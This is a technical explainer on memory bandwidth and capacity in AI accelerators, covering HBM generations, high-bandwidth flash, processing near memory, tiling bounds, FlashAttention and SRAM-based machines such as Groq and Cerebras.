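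### From one stack to a whole chip

Multiplying the bandwidth of one memory stack by the number of stacks gives a total to compare with the manufacturer's figure. Working backward from the manufacturer's figure gives the speed of each pin.

| | Stacks | Total pins | TB/s at the pin speed above | TB/s listed by the maker | Implied Gb/s per pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 5,120 | 4.1 | 3.35 | 5.2 |
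| Rubin | 8 | 16,384 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| MI455X | 12 | 24,576 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 7.6 |

Rubin exceeds the simple estimate because Nvidia uses faster pins than the 8 Gb/s in Ma and Patterson's list. The company first specified 13 TB/s, then asked its suppliers for 9 Gb/s per pin and later for 10 to 11, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026). In March, Micron (2026) announced volume shipments of HBM4 designed for Rubin, with pins running at over 11 Gb/s. Eight of those stacks would supply about 22.5 TB/s, close to the 22 TB/s Nvidia specified in January. The revised figure of 19.2 TB/s requires only 9.4 Gb/s per pin.

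AMD instead widened the memory interface. The MI455X's pins are slightly slower than those of the MI355X, but ServeTheHome notes that its interface is three times as wide. The extra width means each pin can run slower, but AMD has to fit 12 memory stacks around the processor, where chip-to-chip links also need space along the die edge.

Rubin has 5.7 times the bandwidth of the H100 because it has 1.6 times as many memory stacks, twice as many pins per stack and 1.8 times the speed per pin. This was the first time the number of pins per stack had doubled since HBM appeared in 2013, so it may not double again in the next generation.

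### How fast arithmetic and bandwidth have grown

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the most quoted growth rates. It found that over two decades, the peak FLOPS of server chips grew 3 times every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6 times every two years. Compounded over 20 years, peak FLOPS grew about 60,000 times and bandwidth about 100 times. Ma and Patterson compare Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2022 in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific programs use but language models do not. Patel and Singh compare the A100 with the B200 of 2024 in 16-bit arithmetic. The table converts these results to two-year rates and adds Rubin.

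| Comparison | Number format | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Growth per two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server chips over 20 years | mixed | 60,000× | 100× | 3.0 against 1.6 |
| Nvidia GPUs, 2012–2022 | 64-bit | 80× | 17× | 2.4 against 1.8 |
| A100 to B200, 2020–2024 | 16-bit | 7× | 4× | 2.7 against 2.0 |
| H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 | 16-bit | 4.0× | 5.7× | 2.0 against 2.4 |
| H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 | 8-bit | 8.8× | 5.7× | 3.0 against 2.4 |

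The 60,000-fold figure includes gains from smaller number formats. Gholami and colleagues start from the R10000, a 1990s processor, and credit the later switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold increase in compute. If that whole factor is part of the 60,000, removing it leaves at most about a 6,000-fold increase, or 2.4 times every two years. Ma and Patterson's 64-bit comparison gives the same rate. Smaller formats therefore explain a good part of the tripling every two years, but arithmetic outgrew bandwidth even without them.

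The B200's gain in peak arithmetic over the A100 depends on which number formats are compared. In 16-bit arithmetic, the peak rose about sevenfold, from 312 to about 2,250 TFLOPS, partly because the B200 consists of two dies. Comparing the A100's 16-bit rate with the B200's dense 4-bit rate of 9 to 10 PFLOPS gives a rise of about 30 times, with the additional factor of roughly four coming from the smaller numbers. But a 4-bit weight also takes up a quarter of the bytes, so the B200's memory delivers 16 times as many weights per second as the A100's. Arithmetic therefore grew about 1.9 times as much as the supply of weights, nearly the same ratio as at 16 bits.

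From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew faster than peak 16-bit arithmetic. The MI455X also has more bandwidth per FLOP than its predecessor at 16 bits, because its bandwidth rose 2.9 times while its peak doubled. ServeTheHome describes the chip as another rare case in which bandwidth per FLOP rises between generations, but at 8 and 4 bits the ratio fell because the dense peak rose fourfold.

Micron said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that accelerator FLOPS triple every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles (ServeTheHome, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Micron sells HBM, so it benefits from this argument. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit FLOPS grew at the rate Micron gave, but HBM bandwidth grew faster than Micron said.

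### Height, heat and reliability

Memory makers can add capacity by stacking more dies, but the stack has to stay nearly the same height. In a 775-micrometre stack, 12 DRAM dies and a base die average 60 micrometres each, including the gaps between them. With 16 DRAM dies, the average falls to 46 micrometres, which requires dies so thin that they warp easily. According to ServeTheHome, SK hynix roughly halved the chip thickness, the gaps and the solder bump spacing for its 16-high HBM3E.

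Taller stacks are also more likely to fail during manufacturing. If each die had a 99% chance of being attached successfully, 89% of 12-high stacks would work, but only 85% of 16-high ones. A faulty stack can waste many good dies. SK hynix tests each stack before it goes into a package so that bad ones don't also take up expensive interposer space.

Heat from dies deep in the stack has to pass through other dies to escape. The solder bumps between dies and the filler around them slow it down, and SK hynix expects heat to become the main limit above about 20 dies. It proposes hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly. A machine places the dies together at room temperature, and heating them above 200°C then fuses the copper and the surrounding silicon dioxide. Without bumps or gaps, the stack conducts heat better and has room for more or thicker dies.

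HBM also breaks down in use. Micron said HBM problems caused 17% of the unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training (황, 2026, *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM*).

Memory makers cannot rely on denser dies to avoid tall stacks, because DRAM density is growing more slowly than it used to. The 8-gigabit DRAM die appeared in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect quadrupling that capacity to take more than ten years. Earlier fourfold increases took three to six years.

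### Cost and the 2026 shortage

Most of the silicon in a modern GPU package is memory. A Rubin with eight 12-high stacks contains 96 DRAM dies and 8 base dies. Micron says the memory in such a package has more than eight times the total area of the GPU.

HBM also needs about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity. The extra banks, data paths and TSVs take up space on every die, and some dies and stacks fail during the more complicated assembly. Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni said at Hot Chips that the gap was "definitely not getting better" with newer parts.

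The price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per GB/s of bandwidth, according to Ma and Patterson. Their source is a 2024 Citi Research report, so the last part of that rise must be a forecast. Between 2022 and 2025, the price of older DDR4 memory fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per GB/s.

Conventional DRAM also became much more expensive in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices rose 90 to 95% in the first quarter, 58 to 63% in the second and 13 to 18% in the third. Together, these increases left prices about three and a half times as high as at the end of 2025. Price growth slowed in the third quarter because consumer electronics makers could not pass on any more of the cost, rather than because supply improved.

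HBM contributes to this shortage because each gigabyte takes wafer capacity that could have made about three gigabytes of DDR5. HBM sells for about five times as much per bit, so a wafer of it brings in roughly 1.7 times as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5, before the extra cost of stacking. That gives memory makers a strong reason to switch to HBM, although rising DDR5 prices weaken it. Ma and Patterson nevertheless expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to diverge again in the long run.

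Accelerator makers can't solve the problem just by buying more HBM, because it is scarce. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that the HBM shortage, which began in 2025, will last until at least the end of 2027. They add that limited capacity for making interposers and stacking dies has repeatedly held back accelerator production.

### Faster and customised HBM

HBM4 is shipping in 12-high stacks of 36 GB. Micron has sent customers samples of a 16-high, 48 GB version, and SK hynix is qualifying one. The taller stacks hold a third more data but have the same number of pins, so their bandwidth is the same at the same pin speed. At 2.8 TB/s, reading a full stack takes 17 milliseconds instead of 13. A decode step that reads all of memory therefore takes longer, although it can serve more users.

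HBM4E, the next version, is still in development and will add bandwidth mainly through faster pins. At 12 Gb/s per pin, a stack with 2,048 pins would supply about 3.1 TB/s. A chip designer could use HBM4E without changing how software addresses memory, but faster pins and busier DRAM dies add to the heat.

Memory makers also plan to customise the base die for each accelerator. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, SemiAnalysis expects this change to begin with HBM4 and covers custom HBM at OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD. One option is to move the memory controller, the circuit that schedules reads and writes, from the processor to the base die, which frees space on the processor. However, a customer with a custom base die cannot easily switch to another supplier's standard stack during a shortage.

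### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) replaces the DRAM in the stack with flash, the memory used in solid-state drives. Flash is much denser than DRAM, but it responds more slowly and wears out with repeated writing. Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for one unit of each kind of memory. The last row is capacity divided by bandwidth.

| | HBF stack | HBM4 stack at 6.4 Gb/s | DDR5 module |
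|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB | 64 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s | 51 GB/s |
| Power | under 80 W | 40 W | 12 W |
| Delay before a read | microseconds | 10–100 ns | 10–100 ns |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Time to read everything once | 313 ms | 29 ms | 1,250 ms |

HBF is therefore best for data that a chip has to store but seldom reads, such as the experts in a large mixture-of-experts model. Eight stacks would hold 4.1 TB, so one device could store all 1,560 GB of Kimi K3's weights, which would otherwise take six Rubins. The stacks would supply about 12.8 TB/s. Serving one user would require reading 138 GB per token, which limits the device to about 90 tokens per second. The chip cannot request an expert's weights until the model has chosen that expert, so HBF's slow response would delay each of the 93 layers by a few microseconds,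 adding less than a millisecond per token. The 4,096-byte minimum is not a problem either, because each expert takes up about 17 MB.

When the model serves hundreds of users at once, it uses nearly every expert at every step. Reading all the weights then takes about 120 milliseconds, so each user can receive at most 8 tokens per second. The eight Rubins in the earlier calculation gave each of 512 users up to 72 tokens per second, but they had eight times as many processors and stacks of memory.

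The device would also need some HBM or other DRAM for the KV cache. Ma and Patterson consider flash unsuitable for caches that change with every token, because the constant writes would wear it out. They suggest using it for weights and for slowly changing reference material, such as a collection of documents. But Sandisk, which first proposed HBF, includes large KV caches among its uses.

Sandisk claims that one GPU with HBF can hold a model that would otherwise need eight GPUs with HBM, and that four HBF GPUs can match the output of those eight. StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* (2026) notes that both claims come from Sandisk's internal testing of an unreleased product, and that Sandisk's chart has no scale for tokens per second.

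Modelling by the GPU design company OXMIQ Labs is less favourable to HBF. It compares racks of 72 GPUs at equal cost and power, running the trillion-weight Kimi K2 in 4 bits. Tom's Hardware's *High Bandwidth Flash promises massive bandwidth and capacity* (2026) reports that replacing HBM with HBF raised the rack's capacity from 20.7 to 294.9 TB but cut its bandwidth by 42%, from 1,584 to 922 TB/s. The HBM figure assumes 22 TB/s per GPU, and with Rubin's revised bandwidth the loss would be about a third.

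In OXMIQ's model, an HBF rack could run 72 copies of Kimi K2, one per GPU, while an HBM rack could run nine. This somewhat overstates HBF's advantage. The weights take roughly 500 GB at 4 bits, which two Rubin GPUs can hold, so the eight GPUs OXMIQ assigns to each HBM copy presumably leave a lot of room for caches. Each HBM copy would also have almost 14 times the bandwidth of an HBF copy.

No accelerator ships with HBF yet. Sandisk and SK hynix published the first specification in August 2026, with bandwidths of about 0.4, 1.5 and 3 TB/s per stack. Sandisk finished designing its first die the same month. It had promised samples for late 2026 but now plans them for 2027, and TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) puts mass production in 2028. Google and the chip designer Tenstorrent have joined the consortium, but Nvidia is not among the named members, according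 to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*. Patterson and Ma recommended HBF in January, and Patterson has since become an adviser to the consortium.

### Memory stacked on logic

Memory beside a processor can connect only along the processor's edge, while memory directly above or below it can connect across the whole area of the die. Ma and Patterson describe two ways to stack memory and logic. The simpler one puts arithmetic circuits in the base die of an HBM stack. The DRAM interface stays the same, so bandwidth does not rise, but data travels a shorter distance and moving it uses a half to a third of the power. The other uses a new, wider connection between memory and logic, which raises bandwidth but requires custom memory.

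Both designs trap heat, because a stack has less surface to cool than dies side by side. Designers can reduce the heat by running the arithmetic at a lower clock speed and voltage. That lowers peak FLOPS but would barely slow a chip built for decode. Such a chip would look poor on a specification sheet and be a bad choice for training. Their use for large language models in data centres is still only proposed.

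### Processing near and inside memory

Stacking logic under memory is one form of processing near memory, where the arithmetic circuits sit on a separate die close to the DRAM. Processing in memory puts the circuits on the DRAM die itself, next to the banks, so they can use data without sending it through the external pins. Samsung's HBM-PIM reads 4.92 TB/s internally but only 1.23 TB/s through its pins, according to Patel and Singh.

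SK hynix's AiMX, a prototype built from the company's processing-in-memory chips, generates about 330 tokens per second for one user of the language model OPT-6.7B. With 16-bit weights, an H100 could not exceed 250 tokens per second, because it would have to read 13.4 GB for every token. But OPT-6.7B is tiny by current standards, and serving a single user is the case that suits the prototype best. When many users share each weight, the limited arithmetic in each memory chip limits its speed.

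Larger models are also hard to divide among in-memory processors. Each processor works on a bank of about 32 to 64 MB, so software would have to split the 70 GB of an 8-bit Llama 3 70B into more than a thousand pieces that rarely exchange data. A near-memory design can use pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so it needs no more than five. In-memory processors also take up space that could hold data, and a manufacturing process designed for DRAM makes slower, less efficient logic.

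For these reasons, Ma and Patterson prefer processing near memory in data centres. Patel and Singh see a role for processing in memory alongside a GPU. The GPU would handle the large matrix multiplications, and the memory would handle attention. Attention suits processing in memory because batching does not raise its arithmetic intensity. In simulation, AttAcc, a research design of this kind, ran a model with 175 billion weights up to 2.8 times as fast as a conventional system with the same memory capacity.

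UPMEM already sells ordinary-looking memory modules with simple processors beside the DRAM, though they are not built for language models. Qualcomm plans to release the AI250, a near-memory accelerator, in 2027 and claims more than ten times the effective memory bandwidth of its AI200. The AI200 uses LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, so the claimed gain is not relative to HBM.

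## On-chip memory: what it saves and what it cannot hold

HBM bandwidth is expensive to add, so programmers and chip designers also try to read HBM less often. Once a number is in SRAM, the chip can use it many times without fetching it again. This reuse means HBM bandwidth rarely limits large matrix multiplications. It helps text generation far less, unless the whole model fits on the chip.

### Tiling

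Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds, and each uses one number from each matrix. A chip that fetched both 16-bit numbers from HBM every time would move 4 bytes for every 2 FLOPs. At 0.5 FLOPs per byte, an H100 could not exceed 1.7 TFLOPS.

Tiling removes most of this traffic. The program divides the matrices into square tiles of b × b numbers and calculates one tile of the output at a time:

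1. Load a tile of each input matrix into SRAM.
2. Multiply the two tiles and add the result to the output tile, which stays on the chip.
3. Repeat with the next pair of input tiles until the output tile is complete.
4. Write the output tile to HBM and start on the next one.

Each pair of input tiles contains 2b² numbers and provides 2b³ FLOPs of work, because the chip uses every number b times. Ignoring the final write, the arithmetic intensity is

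2b³ ÷ (2b² × bytes per number) = b ÷ bytes per number

The three tiles hold 3b² numbers, so the largest b that fits grows with the square root of the SRAM capacity. Quadrupling the SRAM doubles the arithmetic intensity and halves the HBM traffic.

To reach the H100's 16-bit ridge point of 295 FLOPs per byte, the tile width b has to be 590. Three tiles of that size take up 2.1 MB, or 2.8 MB if the chip keeps the output tile's running sums in 32 bits. The H100's 50 MB L2 cache could hold three 16-bit tiles with b at about 2,900, which gives an intensity of 1,440 FLOPs per byte, almost five times the ridge point. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices with 590-wide tiles moves about 3.7 GB, which takes 1.11 milliseconds, the same time as the arithmetic. With 2,900-wide tiles, the traffic falls to under 1 GB.

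An SM's 228 KiB of shared memory can hold three tiles with b at about 197, which gives an intensity of 99. If every SM fetched its own tiles from HBM, the chip could reach only a third of its peak. The L2 cache prevents this because SMs working on neighbouring parts of the output share many inputs, so one fetch from HBM can serve several SMs. When each SM computes a 128 × 256 block, the 132 SMs together cover as many outputs as a square tile about 2,080 wide.

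Each SM still has to read its inputs from the L2 cache. For a 128 × 256 block at 16 bits, it does about 85 FLOPs per byte read, and the cache's ridge point is roughly 80 to 125 FLOPs per byte. A large multiplication on the H100 therefore leaves plenty of HBM bandwidth unused but little or no L2 bandwidth.

Newer chips need similar amounts of SRAM to reach their ridge points. Rubin needs 1.0 MB of tiles at 16 bits and 2.5 MB at 8 bits, and the MI455X needs 1.1 MB and 2.2 MB.

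### The lower bound on memory traffic

Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, proved that tiling is close to the best possible method. They modelled a calculation as a game with coloured pebbles on a diagram of its operations. A red pebble on an operation means its result is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means it is in slow memory. The player can do an operation only when all its inputs have red pebbles, and can use at most S red pebbles at a time. Swapping between colours represents a read or a write, and the player tries to finish with as few swaps as possible.

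The proof for matrix multiplication divides the calculation into stretches with S reads and writes each. In one stretch the chip can use at most 2S numbers from outside, the S that were already in fast memory and the S that arrive. The question is how many multiplications those numbers allow. Call their count T, and sort the rows of the first matrix into two groups:

- Rows with at least √T of their numbers in fast memory. There can be at most √T such rows. Each number from the second matrix takes part in one multiplication per row, so these rows allow at most T × √T multiplications.
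- All other rows. Each output in these rows can use fewer than √T of the numbers. A stretch can work on at most T outputs, so these rows also allow at most T × √T.

One stretch therefore does at most about S√S multiplications, apart from a constant factor. The whole job has n³, so it needs at least n³ ÷ S√S stretches. With S transfers in each, the total traffic is at least proportional to

n³ ÷ √S

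The bound covers every order in which a program could do the ordinary n³ multiplications, so better scheduling cannot beat the square root.

*A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* later supplied the constant, giving a lower bound whose leading term is 2n³ ÷ √S numbers moved. The three-tile method moves about 1.7 times that many because input tiles take up two thirds of its SRAM. A program can get close to the bound by keeping a larger output tile and loading only one column and one row of the inputs at a time. On the H100, that would cut the SRAM needed to reach the 16-bit ridge point from 2.1 MB to about 0.7 MB.

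### Kung's rule for growing chips

Five years later, Kung asked in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures* how much on-chip memory a faster processor needs. He called a processor balanced when its arithmetic takes as long as its data transfers. If its arithmetic rate grows by a factor of *a* relative to its bandwidth, it must do *a* times as many operations per number transferred to restore the balance. For matrix multiplication, that takes *a*² times as much memory, because the number of operations per number transferred grows only with the square root of memory capacity.

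| Calculation | Memory needed, if the balanced processor had M words |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | a² × M |
| Simulation on a grid with d dimensions | aᵈ × M |
| Sorting, fast Fourier transform | Mᵃ |
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | no amount is enough |

As arithmetic gets faster, sorting needs far more additional memory than matrix multiplication does. A balanced sorting processor with 1,000 words of memory would need a million words to stay balanced if its arithmetic rate doubled.

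From the H100 to Rubin, the 8-bit ridge point rose by a factor of 1.54. Kung's rule requires 2.4 times as much SRAM, which matches the increase in tile storage from 1.0 to 2.5 MB. The rule is much harder to satisfy over longer periods. In the two decades that Gholami and colleagues studied, arithmetic grew about 600 times as much as bandwidth. A processor that was balanced at the start would have needed 360,000 times as much on-chip memory by the end. Without the gains from smaller number formats, the figure is still about 3,600.

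### FlashAttention

Matrix multiplication was easy to tile because each output is a sum, which the chip can build up in pieces. Attention was harder to tile. In each attention head, the model compares every token's query, a list of numbers, with the keys of other tokens, so a passage of N tokens produces an N × N table of scores. The softmax step then turns each row into shares that add up to one, which the model uses to average the tokens' values.

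A standard program writes the table of scores to HBM, reads it back for the softmax, then writes the shares and reads those back too. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports one test in which 64 passages of 1,024 tokens went through 16 heads. At 16 bits per number, all the score tables take 2.1 GB, while the queries take 0.13 GB.

The difficulty is that softmax divides each exponential by the sum over the whole row, so it appears to need the whole row at once. To avoid overflow, programs also subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials. FlashAttention processes the row in blocks and keeps two running figures for it, the largest score so far, m, and the sum of exponentials so far, ℓ. When a new block arrives, it updates them:

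m_new = max(m_old, largest score in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + sum of e^(score − m_new) over the block

For example, if the first block has scores 1 and 3, the maximum m is 3 and the sum ℓ is e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.135. If the second block has a single score of 5, m rises to 5, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻² and adds 1, which gives 1.154. Processing all three scores together gives the same result. The program rescales the partial output by the same factor, so the final answer is exact apart from rounding. It never writes the full table of scores to HBM.

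Training needs the scores again in the backward pass. FlashAttention calculates them a second time from the queries and keys instead of storing them. This adds arithmetic, but it was much faster on Nvidia's A100:

| Forward and backward pass | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOPs) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention and finished in less than a fifth of the time. The absolute FLOP counts look too low, since the two forward matrix multiplications alone should take 275 billion FLOPs at these dimensions. The relative increase is more plausible, because FlashAttention adds one large matrix multiplication to the usual six.

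Dao and colleagues also varied the block size. Larger blocks need fewer passes over the queries, so HBM traffic fell and the forward pass sped up. Beyond a block size of 256, other factors limited the speed, and larger blocks no longer helped.

Their analysis gives the traffic for one head as proportional to N²d² ÷ S, where d is the head size and S is how many numbers the SRAM can hold. For long passages, the standard method's traffic is roughly proportional to N². With d at 64 and 100 KB of SRAM, which holds about 50,000 numbers, d² ÷ S is 0.08, which suggests a twelvefold reduction in traffic. The measured reduction was ninefold.

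Attention is only part of a model, so whole training runs gained less. GPT-2 trained on 1,024-token passages up to three times as fast as it did with common software. BERT-large, trained on 512-token passages, finished 15% sooner than the existing speed record.

### On-chip limits on newer GPUs

Later versions of FlashAttention aimed mainly to keep the Tensor Cores busy. FlashAttention-3 reached up to 75% of the H100's peak, but the Tensor Cores in the next generation of GPUs are harder to keep busy. The B200 does twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per SM and clock cycle as the H100, while each SM reads shared memory and calculates exponentials no faster.

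*FlashAttention-4*, by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, counts the clock cycles for one block of 128 queries and 128 keys with a head size of 128. The Tensor Cores take 1,024 cycles on a B200, half as many as on an H100. Exponentials also take 1,024 cycles, the same as on an H100, and shared-memory reads take 768. If the chip does not overlap the exponentials with the multiplications, the forward pass takes twice as long. In the backward pass, shared-memory traffic takes 3,328 cycles and the Tensor Cores only 2,560, so on-chip bandwidth is the main limit.

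FlashAttention-4 calculates 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic circuits. It also skips the correction for a new largest score unless the correction factor would exceed 256. Each SM in the B200 has an extra 256 KB of memory for Tensor Core results, which frees registers. In the backward pass, SMs work in pairs, and each loads half of an input and shares it with the other. FlashAttention-4 reached up to 1,613 TFLOPS on a B200, or 71% of peak.

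*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) describes a program that in some cases replaces the running maximum with a constant, which removes the corrections altogether. It also uses a cruder approximation for the exponentials. On passages of 32,768 tokens, its forward pass reached 1,787 TFLOPS, compared with 1,583 for FlashAttention-4 in the same test. But the program was less precise. The largest relative error in one of the training gradients was about six times as high, though still within the limit the researchers had set.

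These most favourable results are for attention between every pair of tokens. When each token was compared only with earlier ones, as in ordinary language models, the new program was 1.5% slower than FlashAttention-4 in the forward pass and 8% faster in the backward pass.

One of Stashuk and colleagues' profiles shows how little HBM now matters here. In an earlier version of their backward pass, the Tensor Cores were active 75% of the time and the DRAM 3%. In a forward-pass profile, the Tensor Cores were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing the remaining idle time would have raised the speed by less than 4%. A chip this busy and still below its peak FLOPS is probably running at a reduced clock speed. The researchers recorded the forward-pass profile at a 750-watt limit, below the 1,000 watts of their main tests.

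### Why tiling does not speed up decode

All these gains depend on using each number many times. Decoding for a single user uses each weight only once per token, which is the case in Kung's table where no amount of memory can restore the balance between computation and I/O.

Batching raises the number of times each weight is used to one per user, but more SRAM does not raise it further. With 32 users, a 590 × 590 tile of weights has only 32 columns of inputs to multiply, and those inputs already fit on the chip. For a layer that takes 8,192 numbers per user, they take up 0.5 MB at 16 bits.

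FlashAttention's main saving also shrinks in decode, because a new token has one row of scores per head instead of a full table. After 4,096 tokens, the eight heads that share a set of keys and values in Llama 3 70B produce about 33,000 scores but read about a million numbers in keys and values, so keeping the scores on the chip avoids only a few percent of the traffic.

A chip could instead keep some weights in SRAM permanently. The H100's L2 cache could hold 0.07% of Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, and the Maia 200's SRAM could hold 0.4%, so HBM traffic would fall by the same fractions. Even holding half the weights would only halve the time spent reading weights. To eliminate HBM traffic, the machine has to hold the entire model and the KV caches in SRAM.

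### Why chips have so little SRAM

An SRAM cell usually takes six transistors to store one bit, whereas a DRAM cell takes one transistor and a capacitor. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (Tam, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the area of an SRAM cell as about 140 F² and that of a DRAM cell as 6 to 12 F², where F is the smallest feature a process can make. At the same feature size, SRAM therefore takes about 12 to 23 times as much area per bit.

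For decades, each new manufacturing process made SRAM cells smaller, but the shrinking has almost stopped. The table shows the densest cells at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's leading GPUs.

| TSMC process | SRAM cell (square micrometres) |
|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 |
| N3 | about 0.020 |
| N3E | 0.021 |
| N2 | 0.021 |

Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that the SRAM cell shrank by 5% from N5 to N3, while density otherwise improved 1.6 to 1.7 times. In N3E, a cheaper version of N3, the cell is no smaller than in N5, as James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* also notes. If SRAM takes up half of an N5 chip, moving the design to N3 would shrink the chip by only about a fifth, and SRAM would then fill about 60% of it.

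Reports give different sizes for the SRAM cell in TSMC's N2 process. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave 0.0175 square micrometres before TSMC presented a conference paper. Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* reports that TSMC gave 0.021 at a later conference in February 2025, and IEEE Spectrum (2025) reports the same figure. The later figure is more reliable because it comes with an explanation. TSMC raised SRAM density by about 10%, to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, mainly by reducing the area of the circuits around the cells. That saving is hard to repeat because the cells already take up about 80% of the area.

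An 800-square-millimetre die containing only SRAM would hold 3.8 GB at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. Llama 3 70B at 8 bits per weight would need 19 such dies, with no room left for arithmetic circuits. A 36 GB stack of HBM4 covers about 141 square millimetres of a package. The same capacity in SRAM would cover 54 times that area, partly because the HBM stack has 12 layers of DRAM.

### Groq's chips and Cerebras's wafer

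Two American companies built machines that keep the model in SRAM anyway. Groq connects many ordinary-sized chips. Each has about 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s, and a compiler schedules every operation in advance so that no chip waits unpredictably for data. Cerebras makes its WSE-3 processor from a whole silicon wafer. It covers 46,225 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores, 44 GB of SRAM and a total bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, according to Patel and Singh. The cores and wiring share the wafer with the memory, so the wafer averages only 7.6 megabits of SRAM per square millimetre.

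Davies and colleagues modelled a hypothetical SRAM chip with 512 MB of memory, 117 TB/s of bandwidth, and half the arithmetic throughput of their HBM design. The table compares these machines with HBM GPUs, counting only model weights, which take up 70 GB for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits and 1,560 GB for Kimi K3.

| | Capacity | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Devices for Llama 3 70B | Devices for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
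| Groq chip | 0.23 GB | 80 | 305 | 6,800 |
| Modelled SRAM chip | 0.512 GB | 117 | 137 | 3,050 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 | 2 | 36 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 1 | 20 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 | 1 | 6 |

A mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3 suits SRAM particularly badly, because the machine has to hold even the rarely used experts in its most expensive memory.

SRAM machines also gain less from batching, because they have less idle arithmetic capacity for additional users. Groq's chip peaks at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a ridge point of about 9 operations per byte of SRAM traffic. By the roofline test, its arithmetic units are fully busy once about five users share each weight, compared with about 295 on an H100.

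### Speed, cost and power

A Groq system for Llama 2 or Llama 3 70B uses about 576 chips in nine racks, more than the weights alone require. Patel and Singh put its speed at about 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times that of an H100. That ratio depends on a slow H100 baseline of about 30 tokens per second. The decode formula gives an upper limit of 96 for one user on two H100s with 8-bit weights.

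Memory bandwidth no longer limits the Groq system's speed. Even if the chips worked one after another, reading 70 GB at 80 TB/s would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow more than 1,100 tokens per second. Much of the remaining time per token probably goes to delays within and between the hundreds of chips.

The total output depends on how many users' caches fit in memory. The 576 chips have 132 GB of SRAM, and 8-bit weights take up 70 GB. The remaining 62 GB or so can hold caches for about 250 requests averaging 1,536 tokens each. If every user still received 300 tokens per second, the system would produce 75,000 tokens per second in total, or 130 per chip. The next table compares this with the limits for two H100s, with energy based on the H100's 700-watt rating.

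| | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, 576 chips | about 300 | about 130 | 1–3 joules |
| Two H100s, 1 user | up to 96 | up to 48 | at least 15 joules |
| Two H100s, 350 users | up to 43 | up to 7,450 | at least 0.09 joules |

Real H100 systems usually reach 20 to 50% of such limits. At that rate, a full batch uses about 0.2 to 0.5 joules per token and still produces at least ten times as many tokens per chip as the Groq system. The H100 figures leave out power for host computers and cooling, and a Groq chip may cost less than an H100, so the gap in total cost could be quite different. But the Groq system clearly uses less energy per token than GPUs serving one user and more than GPUs serving hundreds.

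Davies and colleagues' model gave a similar result, using tokens per second per watt as a stand-in for cost. For Llama 3 70B with short contexts, a hypothetical wafer-scale machine was at least ten times as efficient as their HBM baseline at very high speeds per user. At low speeds per user, where HBM systems can use large batches, the DRAM designs were nearly ten times as cost-effective as both SRAM designs.

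Long contexts put the SRAM designs at a further disadvantage. One user with 131,072 tokens of Llama 3 70B context needs 21.5 GB of cache at 8 bits, which would fill another 42 of the modelled 512 MB chips. The study concludes that its SRAM designs cannot serve such contexts even for this relatively small model, yet its summary lists SRAM among the technologies that could sustain 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for each user with 128K contexts. SRAM machines can probably serve long contexts if they are large enough, but at a very high price per user.

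### The case against SRAM-only machines, and the buyers

Ma and Patterson call SRAM-only designs "insufficient". They argue that the approach was plausible when Groq and Cerebras started about a decade ago, but that language models soon outgrew the SRAM and both companies later had to add external DRAM. Cerebras's current system can attach up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory, which is enough to train very large models, but weights stored there cannot be read at the wafer's on-chip bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s.

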